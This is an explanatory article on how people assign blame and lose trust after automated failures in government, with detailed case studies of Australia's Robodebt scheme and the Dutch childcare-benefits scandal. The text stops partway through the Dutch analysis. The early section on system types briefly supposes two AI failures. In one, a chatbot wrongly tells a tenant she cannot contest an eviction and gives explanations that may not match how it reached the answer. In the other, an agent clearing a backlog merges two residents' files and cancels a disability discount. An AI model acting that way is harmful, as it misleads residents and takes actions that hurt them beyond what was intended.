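# Public trust and blame after automated failures in government services

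## What counts as an automated failure, and what do trust and blame mean here?

Governments use software to set benefits, look for fraud and answer residents' questions. An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person, using fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Such systems sometimes harm large numbers of people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and Michigan's unemployment fraud system are among the best-known cases, and all three raised the question of who was to blame. Scholars of public administration, law, psychology and philosophy study how people assign blame for such failures and how the failures affect trust in government.

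An automated failure is harm to people caused by a decision, answer or action that software produced or largely determined. Software can cause such a failure even when it works exactly as its programmers intended, for example by depriving people of money they are legally owed.

### Four kinds of system

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five types by what each lets officials and citizens do, such as inspect or contest a decision. Four types are enough for questions of blame, because learned models that experts can read and learned models that they cannot, which the paper treats as separate types, can both produce risk scores.

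Fixed-rule systems follow instructions that programmers wrote by hand. They fail when a programmer gets a rule wrong, or when a sensible rule doesn't suit some people's circumstances. For example, if a heating allowance goes to households under a monthly income limit, and the code counts a yearly tax refund as one month's pay, every household that receives a refund in March loses its allowance in April. In principle, anyone who reads the code can find that fault. But Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for a person to follow, and that a rule that looks neutral can still discriminate. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

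A risk-scoring model finds patterns in old records and gives each new case a number. It can be accurate on average but wrong about a particular person, and it can reproduce old prejudices. Suppose a city's fraud inspectors spent ten years visiting mostly one district. A model that learns from their files will give applicants from that district high scores, and they will wait months for money that people elsewhere in the city get in a week. How easily anyone can discover this depends on the model. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a fairly simple statistical formula to score families for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and an auditor can read the weight on each factor. With a deep neural network, an auditor can do little more than enter cases and look at the scores.

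Text generators answer in ordinary language, usually using a model trained by an outside company, and they can state falsehoods fluently. For example, a tenant might ask a city chatbot whether she can still contest an eviction notice after ten days. The chatbot says she cannot, although the law gives her thirty days, so she packs to move out. No official has made a decision about her, so her file shows no error. If she asks the chatbot for an explanation, it will give a plausible one that may not match how it produced the answer.

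An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools and records, with limited human direction. The failure can lie in the sequence of steps, even when each one looks routine. For example, an official might tell an agent to clear a backlog of address changes, and the agent might merge the files of two residents with the same name, close one as a duplicate and cancel the disability discount attached to it. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that officials who use agents need to monitor them while they run, instead of relying on checks afterwards.

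### Where the harm comes from, and why scale matters

In the heating allowance case, the calculation is faulty because the software computes something other than what the law requires. In other cases, the software calculates correctly but the policy is at fault. For example, a ministry may have its software reclaim a whole year of benefit from anyone who missed one form. The software may do this without any error in arithmetic, and a court may still hold the policy unlawful. Harm can also come from having no way to appeal. Every system makes some mistakes, as human officials do, but a mistake does lasting damage when the letter gives no reason and the official who answers the phone cannot change the record.

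These sources of harm have different culprits. For a miscoded rule, they are the programmers and the supplier, the outside company that builds, sells or runs a system for a public body. For a harsh policy, they are ministers and legislators, and for a dead phone line, the managers of the service. Real cases often involve several of these sources, which is one reason "the computer got it wrong" is rarely a full account.

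Scale makes each of them worse. Individual case managers used to deal with citizens directly and had substantial discretion. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes how digital systems have moved much of that discretion to the IT experts who translate legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. As a hypothetical example, if a caseworker with 300 files misreads a rule that affects one household in fifty, six households suffer, and somebody may notice that a colleague applies the rule differently. If software applies the same misreading to 300,000 files, it harms 6,000 households in the same way, with no correct decisions for comparison. An appeals office staffed for a few dozen complaints a month then receives thousands.

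### Responsibility, blame, accountability and liability

In everyday English, people use these words interchangeably, but the words can apply to different people. In one invented case, a city stops Anna's disability benefit because its software has counted a loan from her brother as income. A programmer at the supplier wrote the rule that treats every deposit as income. A caseworker approved the stop as the "human in the loop", the official who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. The caseworker works under the director of the benefits office and the elected councillor in charge of welfare.

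People are causally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions brought it about. They are functionally responsible if their office gives them a legal, moral or social duty for the outcome, whoever caused it. The programmer is causally responsible for Anna's loss, and so is the caseworker, who could have asked about the deposit. The councillor has never heard of Anna but is still functionally responsible. In *Citizen blame attributions for government fiscal crises*, Wei, Petrovsky and Ni tested the role of causal responsibility with a survey experiment in China. Respondents blamed government leaders less for a budget crisis when professional experts had played a larger part in the budgeting, or when the locality had suffered a severe outside shock. These results fit causal reasoning and raise the question of whether software can shield politicians as experts apparently do.

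Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, accept that a machine, or even the weather, can be causally responsible for an event, but they reserve moral responsibility for human beings because it requires moral agency, freedom and knowledge. Anna's caseworker may lack that knowledge. If her screen shows only "stop payment", she has no independent grounds for disagreeing. She may still be at fault, since ignorance that comes from negligence is no excuse, but her share of the fault depends heavily on what other people allowed her to see.

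Blame is the judgement that someone is at fault for a harm, usually combined with a wish that they answer for it. It goes a step beyond responsibility. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025) builds on a psychological model in which people first decide who is responsible and then judge what should follow. Anna might accept that the councillor is responsible but not blame him, because his predecessor signed the contract. She might blame the caseworker instead, because the caseworker's name is the only one on the letter.

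In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Bovens defined accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Parliaments, courts, auditors and ombudsmen are all forums. An agency that publishes its source code has been transparent, but under this definition it has not yet been accountable. In Anna's city, the director must appear before the council and explain, no matter who wrote the rule.

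Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to remedy a harm or bear a penalty for it. Bovens observes that courts often hold the whole organisation liable, so they don't have to work out which official did what. The city would then compensate Anna, and no individual would pay anything.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Anna's case involves four people. A national system may involve hundreds, many of whom have changed jobs by the time the harm is discovered. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

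In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) sees some hope of assigning individual responsibility for such failures. Under the usual test, he writes, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Whether someone meets this test depends largely on how the outcome is described. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but somebody did skip the usual safety precautions at the well. Executives also can't plead ignorance merely because they failed to foresee a particular subordinate's mistake, since some patterns of fault are common enough that any competent official should expect them. Thompson concedes, however, that the harm may exceed the total blame an investigator can properly assign to individuals.

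According to Bovens, forums deal with this in four ways. They can hold the organisation to account, or its most senior official, or every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. Judging each contribution is the fairest method and takes the most work. Holding the most senior official to account is quick, but Thompson notes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often ends there. He is equally critical of inquiries that name nobody. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 attributed them partly to a "failure of imagination", which left reformers unable to tell which offices needed redesign. Thompson wants investigators to find both the individual errors and the structural defects, then appoint named overseers who answer for the structure from then on.

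Braham and van Hees use "responsibility void" for an outcome for which none of the people involved is responsible, and "fragmented responsibility" for one in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The two can look alike from outside. Anna's case is fragmented because the programmer is responsible for the crude rule, the caseworker for not asking, and the director for a screen that showed no reasons. But Anna hears each of them point to the others, so she may feel that no one is responsible.

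Andreas Matthias introduced a related idea from the philosophy of technology, the responsibility gap, in 2004. He argued that people can be held responsible only for what they could have known and controlled. Since makers and users cannot predict or control how machines that learn will behave, no one can fairly be blamed for some of what these machines do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that his argument covers only the gap in culpability. They add a gap in everyday explanation between people, a gap in public accountability, where citizens cannot get an account of an agency's decision, and a gap in active responsibility, where the people who build or use a system do not recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm. Bureaucracies can produce such gaps without machines that learn. Contractors keep their methods secret, programmers work out of public view, and data pass through so many agencies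 that a citizen cannot tell whom to ask for a correction.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a special gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges, too, sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the gap to the problems of many hands and collective agency, while *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that AI leaves an abundance of responsible people and no gap. For fixed-rule systems, the sceptics seem to be right about Matthias's argument, because a person wrote every rule and any difficulty in identifying that person is organisational. His argument has more force for AI agents. These philosophers are all asking whom it would be fair to blame. Finding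 out whom people do blame takes surveys and experiments.

### Trust in whom?

Institutional trust is the expectation that a public body will act competently, fairly and lawfully. People trust some parts of the state more than others. *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (OECD, 2026) reports a survey in 33 member countries, where on average 40% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% have little or none. People trust the police, courts, local government and civil service more than the national government. In the same survey, average trust is 37% for national parliaments and 45% for the civil service (ot.gr, 2026). Satisfaction with services is higher still, with 67% of people satisfied with the administrative services they have used (Chronicle.lu, 2026).

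Satisfaction is a judgment of past dealings that only users can make, so it differs from trust, though the two are connected. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* finds that ordinary dealings with public bodies matter particularly for trust in local government and the civil service. A broken benefits system would therefore probably damage trust in those institutions first, and a poll about "the government" alone could miss the damage. According to the same chapter, high satisfaction in normal times probably hides how much these dealings would matter if their quality fell.

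### How to read a vignette experiment

Much of the evidence on blame comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write two or more versions of a short story that differ in one detail, then randomly assign each participant to read one. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, so any difference in their average answers beyond sampling error must come from that detail.

Albrecht and colleagues applied the method to street cleaning. In 2018 they showed 2,277 people in Germany part of a performance report from an invented town of about 20,000 inhabitants. In one version, satisfaction with street cleaning had fallen from 95% to 80%, and in the other it had risen from 80% to 95%. Respondents then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the mayor and the street-cleaning unit were responsible. The unit scored 4.73 after bad news and 4.75 after good news. The mayor scored 4.19 and 4.33,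 a small but statistically significant difference. Respondents were also more willing to hold both to account for decline (4.31 for the mayor, 4.79 for the unit) than to reward them for improvement (3.51 and 4.10).

The experiment randomized only the direction of the news. Every respondent rated both the mayor and the cleaning unit, so the gap between the two ratings shows how the same people rank them. The experiment does not show which feature of a mayor or a cleaning unit produces that gap.

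Vignette experiments have larger limits as evidence about real scandals. The town was invented, so nobody lost their rent money. Albrecht and colleagues chose a moderate change in an everyday service partly to keep strong emotion out, and they caution that judgements on a scale are not the same as complaining, leaving a service or voting. Participants reading a vignette also learn the facts at the outset, including who was involved, whereas the victims of a real failure may spend years trying to find those facts while officials deny that anything is wrong. Such experiments are good evidence for whether one detail increases or reduces blame, but weak evidence for how angry a wronged person will be, or for how long.

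The kind of system in the story also matters. Rystrøm and colleagues found that, of 91 widely cited papers on government AI from 2019 to 2025, 31% used one type of system to motivate the work but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. A result about a risk score may not hold for an AI agent that has closed someone's file.

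## What went wrong in Robodebt, and who answered for it?

Robodebt was an automated decision system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, designed and ran it, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. Many of the debts did not exist. When Justice Murphy (2021) approved the first class-action settlement in the Federal Court case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The broadcaster SBS gives a higher count, about 526,000 people, for the same total.

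### How averaging created debts

Australian law tests a benefit recipient's income each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and Centrelink set their payments accordingly. The tax office held only the total that an employer had paid someone over a year or another long period.

Robodebt's software divided a person's income total from the tax office equally among the fortnights it covered, then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the software sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income by a certain date. If the person did not reply, or sent too little evidence, it treated the averages as real earnings. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and billed the person for the difference between the recalculated benefit and what they had been paid.

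Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. Her job ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefit, with no earnings, which she reports correctly. Let her benefit fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. (This rule is simplified; the real income tests are more complicated.) The software spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000 in each. The false debt follows:

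- for one fortnight on benefit, (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425
- for all 13 fortnights on benefit, 13 × A$425 = A$5,525

She has received exactly what the law allowed, but averaging has moved half her wages from the months when she claimed nothing into the months when she was on benefit. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, but people with steady full-time wages seldom need income support. Students were particularly exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide. An expert report to the later public inquiry, which its author described in The Conversation, found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

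The letters also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually tried to contact the recipient and sought records from third parties. If that failed, officers sometimes averaged income. Robodebt dropped the search for records, so the warehouse worker had to prove that she had earned nothing in January. The letter might reach her years later, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Murphy records that people often had great difficulty finding old payslips and bank statements. The debt notice told them they could ask for a review, but if they neither paid nor won a review, the government could take their tax refunds, draw money from their bank accounts, sue them or add a penalty.

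Felicity Button, one of the six people who brought the class action, spent nearly a year corresponding about a debt she did not owe. SBS reported that she was paying A$20 a week under a repayment plan when the money unexpectedly left her account in September 2017.

### From the first legal warning to the end of the scheme

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services obtained legal advice that using averages to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with social security law. The fullest account of what happened to that advice is *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal body that examines corruption among public officials.

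On 12 February 2015, Human Services sent an Executive Minute to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister. In it, the department projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion, and acknowledged that averaging would require a change in the law. Morrison authorised further work on 20 February. A week later, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a Human Services manager named Mark Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the draft for Cabinet and added a statement that the scheme would not change how income was assessed. On 25 March 2015, Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal based on a document that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

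The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that, despite the deception, the two Social Services officials knew by 25 March that averaging was still in the plan. They had accepted Human Services' argument that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the old use of averaging as a last resort, and so needed no new law.

By the end of 2016, critics were attacking the scheme as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. The later public inquiry found that Social Services officials had misled him. They sent him the unfavourable 2014 advice together with newer, favourable advice, and told him the old advice concerned a different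 proposal. They withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this claim was false.

Meanwhile, individual recipients were winning their cases. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed official decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt about 29 times. The government neither followed those rulings nor appealed them to a court, which would have settled the law. Murphy thought that following the rulings could have avoided much of the hardship. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security, and that the departments bring such rulings to their senior officials' attention.

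Another warning came from PwC, which Human Services hired in 2017 to work out what had gone wrong with the scheme's operation. The department paid the full fee but never took delivery of the final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the department had already shown the minister much the same findings in a presentation. The department feared that a written report would leak or be obtained under freedom-of-information law. One witness, the official who dealt with PwC, described a "fairly dysfunctional department" whose deputies yelled at each other in meetings. In 2018 Renée Leon, by then head of Human Services, asked her chief counsel whether the scheme was lawful, and it continued for another year.

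In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. On 19 November the law firm Gordon Legal filed the class action, and the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Eight days later, in the test case *Amato*, the government agreed to a court declaration that a debt raised from averaged income was invalid.

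### Whom each body held responsible

The courts dealt only with the Commonwealth (the federal government as a legal entity), not with any individual. Lawyers for the recipients alleged that named ministers and officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" and wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was illegal. He said one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation. He also considered the negligence claims weak. The parties settled on the first day of the trial without any admission of liability, so no judge ruled on what ministers or officials knew.

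Murphy was writing before most of the evidence came out. The new government elected in May 2022 set up a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy, and wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. In her July 2023 report, she criticised ministers and officials by name, and in a sealed chapter she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

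The same chapter recommended investigations by the federal police, a legal professional body, department heads and the agency that governs the public service. Canberra Daily reported that all of these had finished by the time the chapter became public. It was unclear how far the public service's own conduct process applied to people who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended amending the Public Service Act to make clear that the public service commissioner could inquire into former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff.

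The National Anti-Corruption Commission initially decided, in April 2024, not to act on the six referrals. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people. Geoffrey Nettle, an independent former judge, reconsidered the decision and found that an investigation was in the public interest. A deputy commissioner then examined all six people and 33 other witnesses in private hearings. The investigation's findings, published in March 2026, were much narrower than the Royal Commission's.

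| Person and role | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager at Human Services | Helped word the Cabinet proposal and did nothing to disclose averaging | Corrupt: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that misled the Ombudsman or aimed to | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
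| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that misled the Ombudsman or aimed to | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal case in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services until Leon | Knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee; acted in 2017 to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
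| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | Not corrupt |

The findings differ partly because the two bodies asked different questions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could make a finding only if conduct met the statutory definition of corruption. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration" but held that maladministration, however harmful, is often not corruption. The two also disagreed about some facts. The Royal Commission had found that Campbell told PwC not to deliver its report. The later investigation concluded that Malisa Golightly, who managed the contract under Campbell, had more likely given that instruction, without Campbell's involvement.

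Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) makes findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The NACC also relied partly on admissions made during its investigation, which prosecutors cannot legally use in a criminal trial. It judged the admissible evidence insufficient and referred neither case to the prosecutor. Both officials had already retired. The NACC made no recommendations because it considered the Royal Commission's reforms enough to prevent a repetition.

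### The disagreement over Scott Morrison

Both inquiries compared the same two documents. The February 2015 Executive Minute to Morrison said that averaging required legislation. The March proposal to Cabinet said that no legislation was required and gave no reason for the change.

The Royal Commission held that a minister who had read the first document had to ask about the second. Morrison knew that the new approach was based on averaging, and the Cabinet Handbook made ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of advice under their names. The Royal Commission reasoned that if he had asked Wilson, she would have told him that Human Services had supposedly given up averaging. The report, as quoted by The New Daily (2023), said he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not inquiring. Morrison completely rejected the findings at the time. The sealed chapter went further, raising the possibility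 that he knew the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided finding out.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission first distinguished ministerial responsibility from corruption. Under the Westminster convention, a minister answers for the department's failings whether or not the minister is personally at fault, whereas corruption depends on personal honesty and good faith. The investigation could have cleared Morrison of corruption on that basis without disputing the Royal Commission's criticism of him. But it also rejected the criticism, finding that he had no reason to realise that the proposal was misleading.

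Its reasons were mostly about how Cabinet works. Departments often disagreed early in a proposal's life and resolved their differences later. Ministers treated the final document as a guarantee from the department heads that those differences had been resolved. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in Morrison's portfolio that year, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, working mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. Other departments had to understand that the savings depended on automatic averaging, and none objected. Every official from the two departments who gave evidence on the point said Morrison had not told them he wanted to avoid legislation.

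The investigation also assumed a different answer to the question Morrison never asked. It thought the head of Social Services would have checked with his staff and replied that the department now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. Morrison could hardly be at fault for accepting that. The disagreement therefore depends partly on who would have answered him. Wilson still believed for some time after February that the scheme would not use averaging, so an answer from her would have exposed the contradiction, at least to a minister who knew where the savings came from.

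The later investigation had new evidence about the old practice of averaging and about when officials changed their minds. However, its account of how the committee worked rests largely on Morrison's testimony, though no witness contradicted it. It also accepts a very low standard of scrutiny for a proposal affecting hundreds of thousands of people. If ministers need not notice that a legal warning has disappeared, they provide little check on their departments. The Royal Commission made the stronger argument about what a minister ought to do, but the evidence of dishonesty was weak.

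Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome. He expressed sympathy for those affected and attributed the failures during his time as minister to officials who had given inaccurate advice. He wrote that "a very different history would have emerged" if Social Services had not withheld its view that the scheme needed legislation. The Royal Commission had called his testimony about the established practice of averaging untrue, and he argued that the new findings vindicated it. They do so only in part, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the practice existed but expressly left open whether anyone had told Morrison about it before the Cabinet decision, as he had testified.

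### Refunds, settlements and the response of those affected

The government announced refunds in May 2020 and began paying them that July. It cancelled the A$1.763 billion in debts and promised to return the A$751 million it had collected. But in court it continued to argue that it was entitled to keep money from some recipients because they had been overpaid, even if its original calculation was invalid.

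The first settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, and mainly covered interest on money that the government should never have held. About 394,000 people received an average of roughly A$260 each after the lawyers' approved costs were deducted. Services Australia (2022), the renamed Department of Human Services, reported that 1.1% of payments were less than A$1. About 202,000 other members of the class received no money because officials had calculated their debts from payslips or bank statements instead of averages, but they still lost the right to sue over the same claims.

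Only 680 of the about 648,000 class members filed objections to the settlement. Objectors described financial hardship, anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and many wrote of their shame at being branded welfare cheats. Murphy found some of the objections heart-wrenching but held that they did not justify refusing the settlement. Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide in 2019 after receiving a debt notice. In a petition, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, his mother wrote that the government cancelled the debt after learning of his death, then used the cancellation as grounds to exclude her from the class action. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Community Legal Centres Australia pointed out that warnings had long gone unheeded, with the scheme outlasting several official inquiries and numerous tribunal defeats.

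Gordon Legal appealed against the first settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission's evidence reopened the question of compensation, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. An announcement on the agreement, published by the Attorney-General's Department, blamed the harm on the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered, which makes an average of A$3,800 each. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement could reach A$548.5 million.

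SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include all the cancelled debts, but the government had collected less than half of them, so it actually paid out less. Even so, the new compensation alone is almost half of the A$1 billion the scheme's designers had expected to save.

Compensation is being paid slowly. On 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reported that Gordon Legal expected to make fixed payments between that month and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment of their losses would wait until at least mid-2028. In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from certain rules that could have reduced them, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). An income-tax exemption was to follow in separate legislation, according to the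 Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The company that financed the litigation is appealing a court's decision to halve its A$71 million commission, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

### How much of the fault lay in the software?

Robodebt's failure was almost entirely in its policy, which treated income averages as proof whenever a recipient failed to provide better evidence. The software made the calculations its designers intended. Correcting the policy meant giving up the projected savings, which depended on using averages this way.

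Automation still made the policy much more harmful. A compliance officer who averaged income as a last resort had at least looked for payslips first, and could handle only a limited number of people. The designers removed that search, which made averaging the default and made it practical to use on hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them sincerely believed that this made no difference in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct partly to his colleagues' "profound ignorance of social security law" and to pressure to meet an unrealistic timetable.

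Secrecy explains why the scheme got past Cabinet and lasted so long. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that with competent independent legal advice in 2015, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all. A new law could have made averaging legal, but the warehouse worker would still have received a bill for A$5,525 that she did not owe.

Opening the legal files would probably have achieved more than opening the code to inspection. Critics had identified the averaging problem by the end of 2016 without the source code, but they did not have the 2014 legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. The government has since adopted another of the commission's recommendations, which requires departments circulating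 a proposal to Cabinet ministers to attach any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation.

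## What went wrong in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and who answered for it?

Robodebt got past Cabinet because officials hid a legal obstacle. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the harshest rule was public, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays benefits, stopped childcare benefit for tens of thousands of parents. It ordered many of them to repay every euro and wrongly treated many as fraudsters. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care. (That number alone does not show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the debts.)

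The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model that had nationality as one of its inputs. Unlike Robodebt's software, the model did not calculate anyone's debt, though people often cite the scandal as a case of an algorithm ruining lives.

### A benefit paid before anyone knew the amount

Since 2005, working parents in the Netherlands have been able to claim back part of their childcare costs. The poorest families can recover more than 90%, and richer families less. Parents estimate their income and childcare hours in advance, and the tax authority pays a monthly sum based on the estimate. After the year ends, it compares the estimate with the actual income, hours and costs. Parents who received too much must pay back the difference.

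This design is risky for people on low incomes, who receive the largest advances and have the least money to repay them. By the time anyone checks the advance, it has already gone to the childminder. Many parents found childminders through private agencies that handled the paperwork. If an agency made mistakes or committed fraud, the tax authority still recovered the money from the parent. Some agencies had told parents that they did not need to pay their own share of the cost.

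Paying first and checking later also makes fraud easier. In 2013, allegations that criminal gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register as residents and claim housing and healthcare benefits caused a national scandal. Politicians demanded tougher enforcement. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new ministerial committee on fraud, and the tax authority set up a team to investigate childminding agencies and other intermediaries. According to DutchNews.nl, a parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the press had exaggerated a more nuanced situation and that the furore helped make the tax authority more aggressive.

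### How the risk model selected applications

In 2013 the tax authority also began using a risk-scoring model for benefits, trained on old applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* criticised the model as a black box because officials received a score but no explanation. An official could therefore have reason to distrust a parent without knowing which facts to check.

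One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was discriminatory and unlawful. Foreign parents need lawful residence to qualify for the benefit, but the tax authority could have checked that without treating foreign citizenship as a sign of risk. The government later disclosed that a low income could also raise an applicant's risk score.

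Accounts of the scandal often confuse the model's citizenship input with dual nationality. A mother with Dutch and Moroccan passports counted as Dutch in the model, so this input did not raise her score. But tax authority staff did use nationality when they searched for organised fraud. In 2018 the authority still held the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although it should have deleted them years earlier. DutchNews.nl reports that the authority admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

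### How a missing €300 became a debt of €10,800

Parents had to prove that they had paid the full cost of their childcare, including the share the benefit did not cover. Under what became known as the "all-or-nothing" rule, a parent who could not prove the whole amount was entitled to no benefit for that year.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and her income entitles her to 90% of it. The tax authority advances her €10,800, and she must add €1,200 of her own. She can prove that she paid €900 of this, but not the last €300, so her proven costs are €11,700. Her debt depends on how the tax authority treats the gap:

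- if the benefit covers 90% of proven costs, she was entitled to 0.9 × €11,700 = €10,530 and repays €270
- under the all-or-nothing rule, she was entitled to nothing and repays €10,800

The second debt is 40 times the first and 36 times the sum she failed to prove. The childminder did look after the child and has been paid nearly in full.

Debt collection could then make matters worse. A debt of €10,800 repaid over two years comes to €450 a month. A parent who could not afford that could normally ask for a plan based on her means. But if the tax authority decided that the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence", she could not get such a plan, and the authority would not cooperate in a voluntary settlement of her debts. Officials often applied this label because the debt was large, without examining what the parent had done. Because the all-or-nothing rule turned small gaps in paperwork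 into large debts, it helped cause parents to be treated as fraudsters.

The tax authority could also deduct the debt from a family's other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes how the authority reclaimed large sums from one mother for eight years, partly by deducting money from her housing, healthcare and child benefits. A court later described a snowball effect that left the family in severe financial need.

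### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

A parent's expected loss can be written as a product of three things:

expected loss = chance of a check × chance that the check finds a fault × amount reclaimed

The tax authority's risk model affected which parents were checked. Officials affected whether a claim passed the check, through the documents they demanded and the mistakes they were willing to overlook. How much a parent had to repay depended on the statute and on how the tax authority and the courts interpreted it.

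An example with invented numbers shows the separate effects of the biased model and the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose there are 10,000 parents who are Dutch citizens and 10,000 who are not, and 5% of each group have the €300 gap in their paperwork. The model sends 2% of the citizens and 6% of the non-citizens for checking, so officials find about 10 citizens and 30 non-citizens with the gap. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the two groups repay €108,000 and €324,000, or €10,800 per parent. If the benefit covers proven costs, they repay €2,700 and €8,100, or €270 per parent. The non-citizens repay three times as much as the citizens under either rule, which is discrimination, but only the all-or-nothing rule makes each repayment large enough to ruin a parent.

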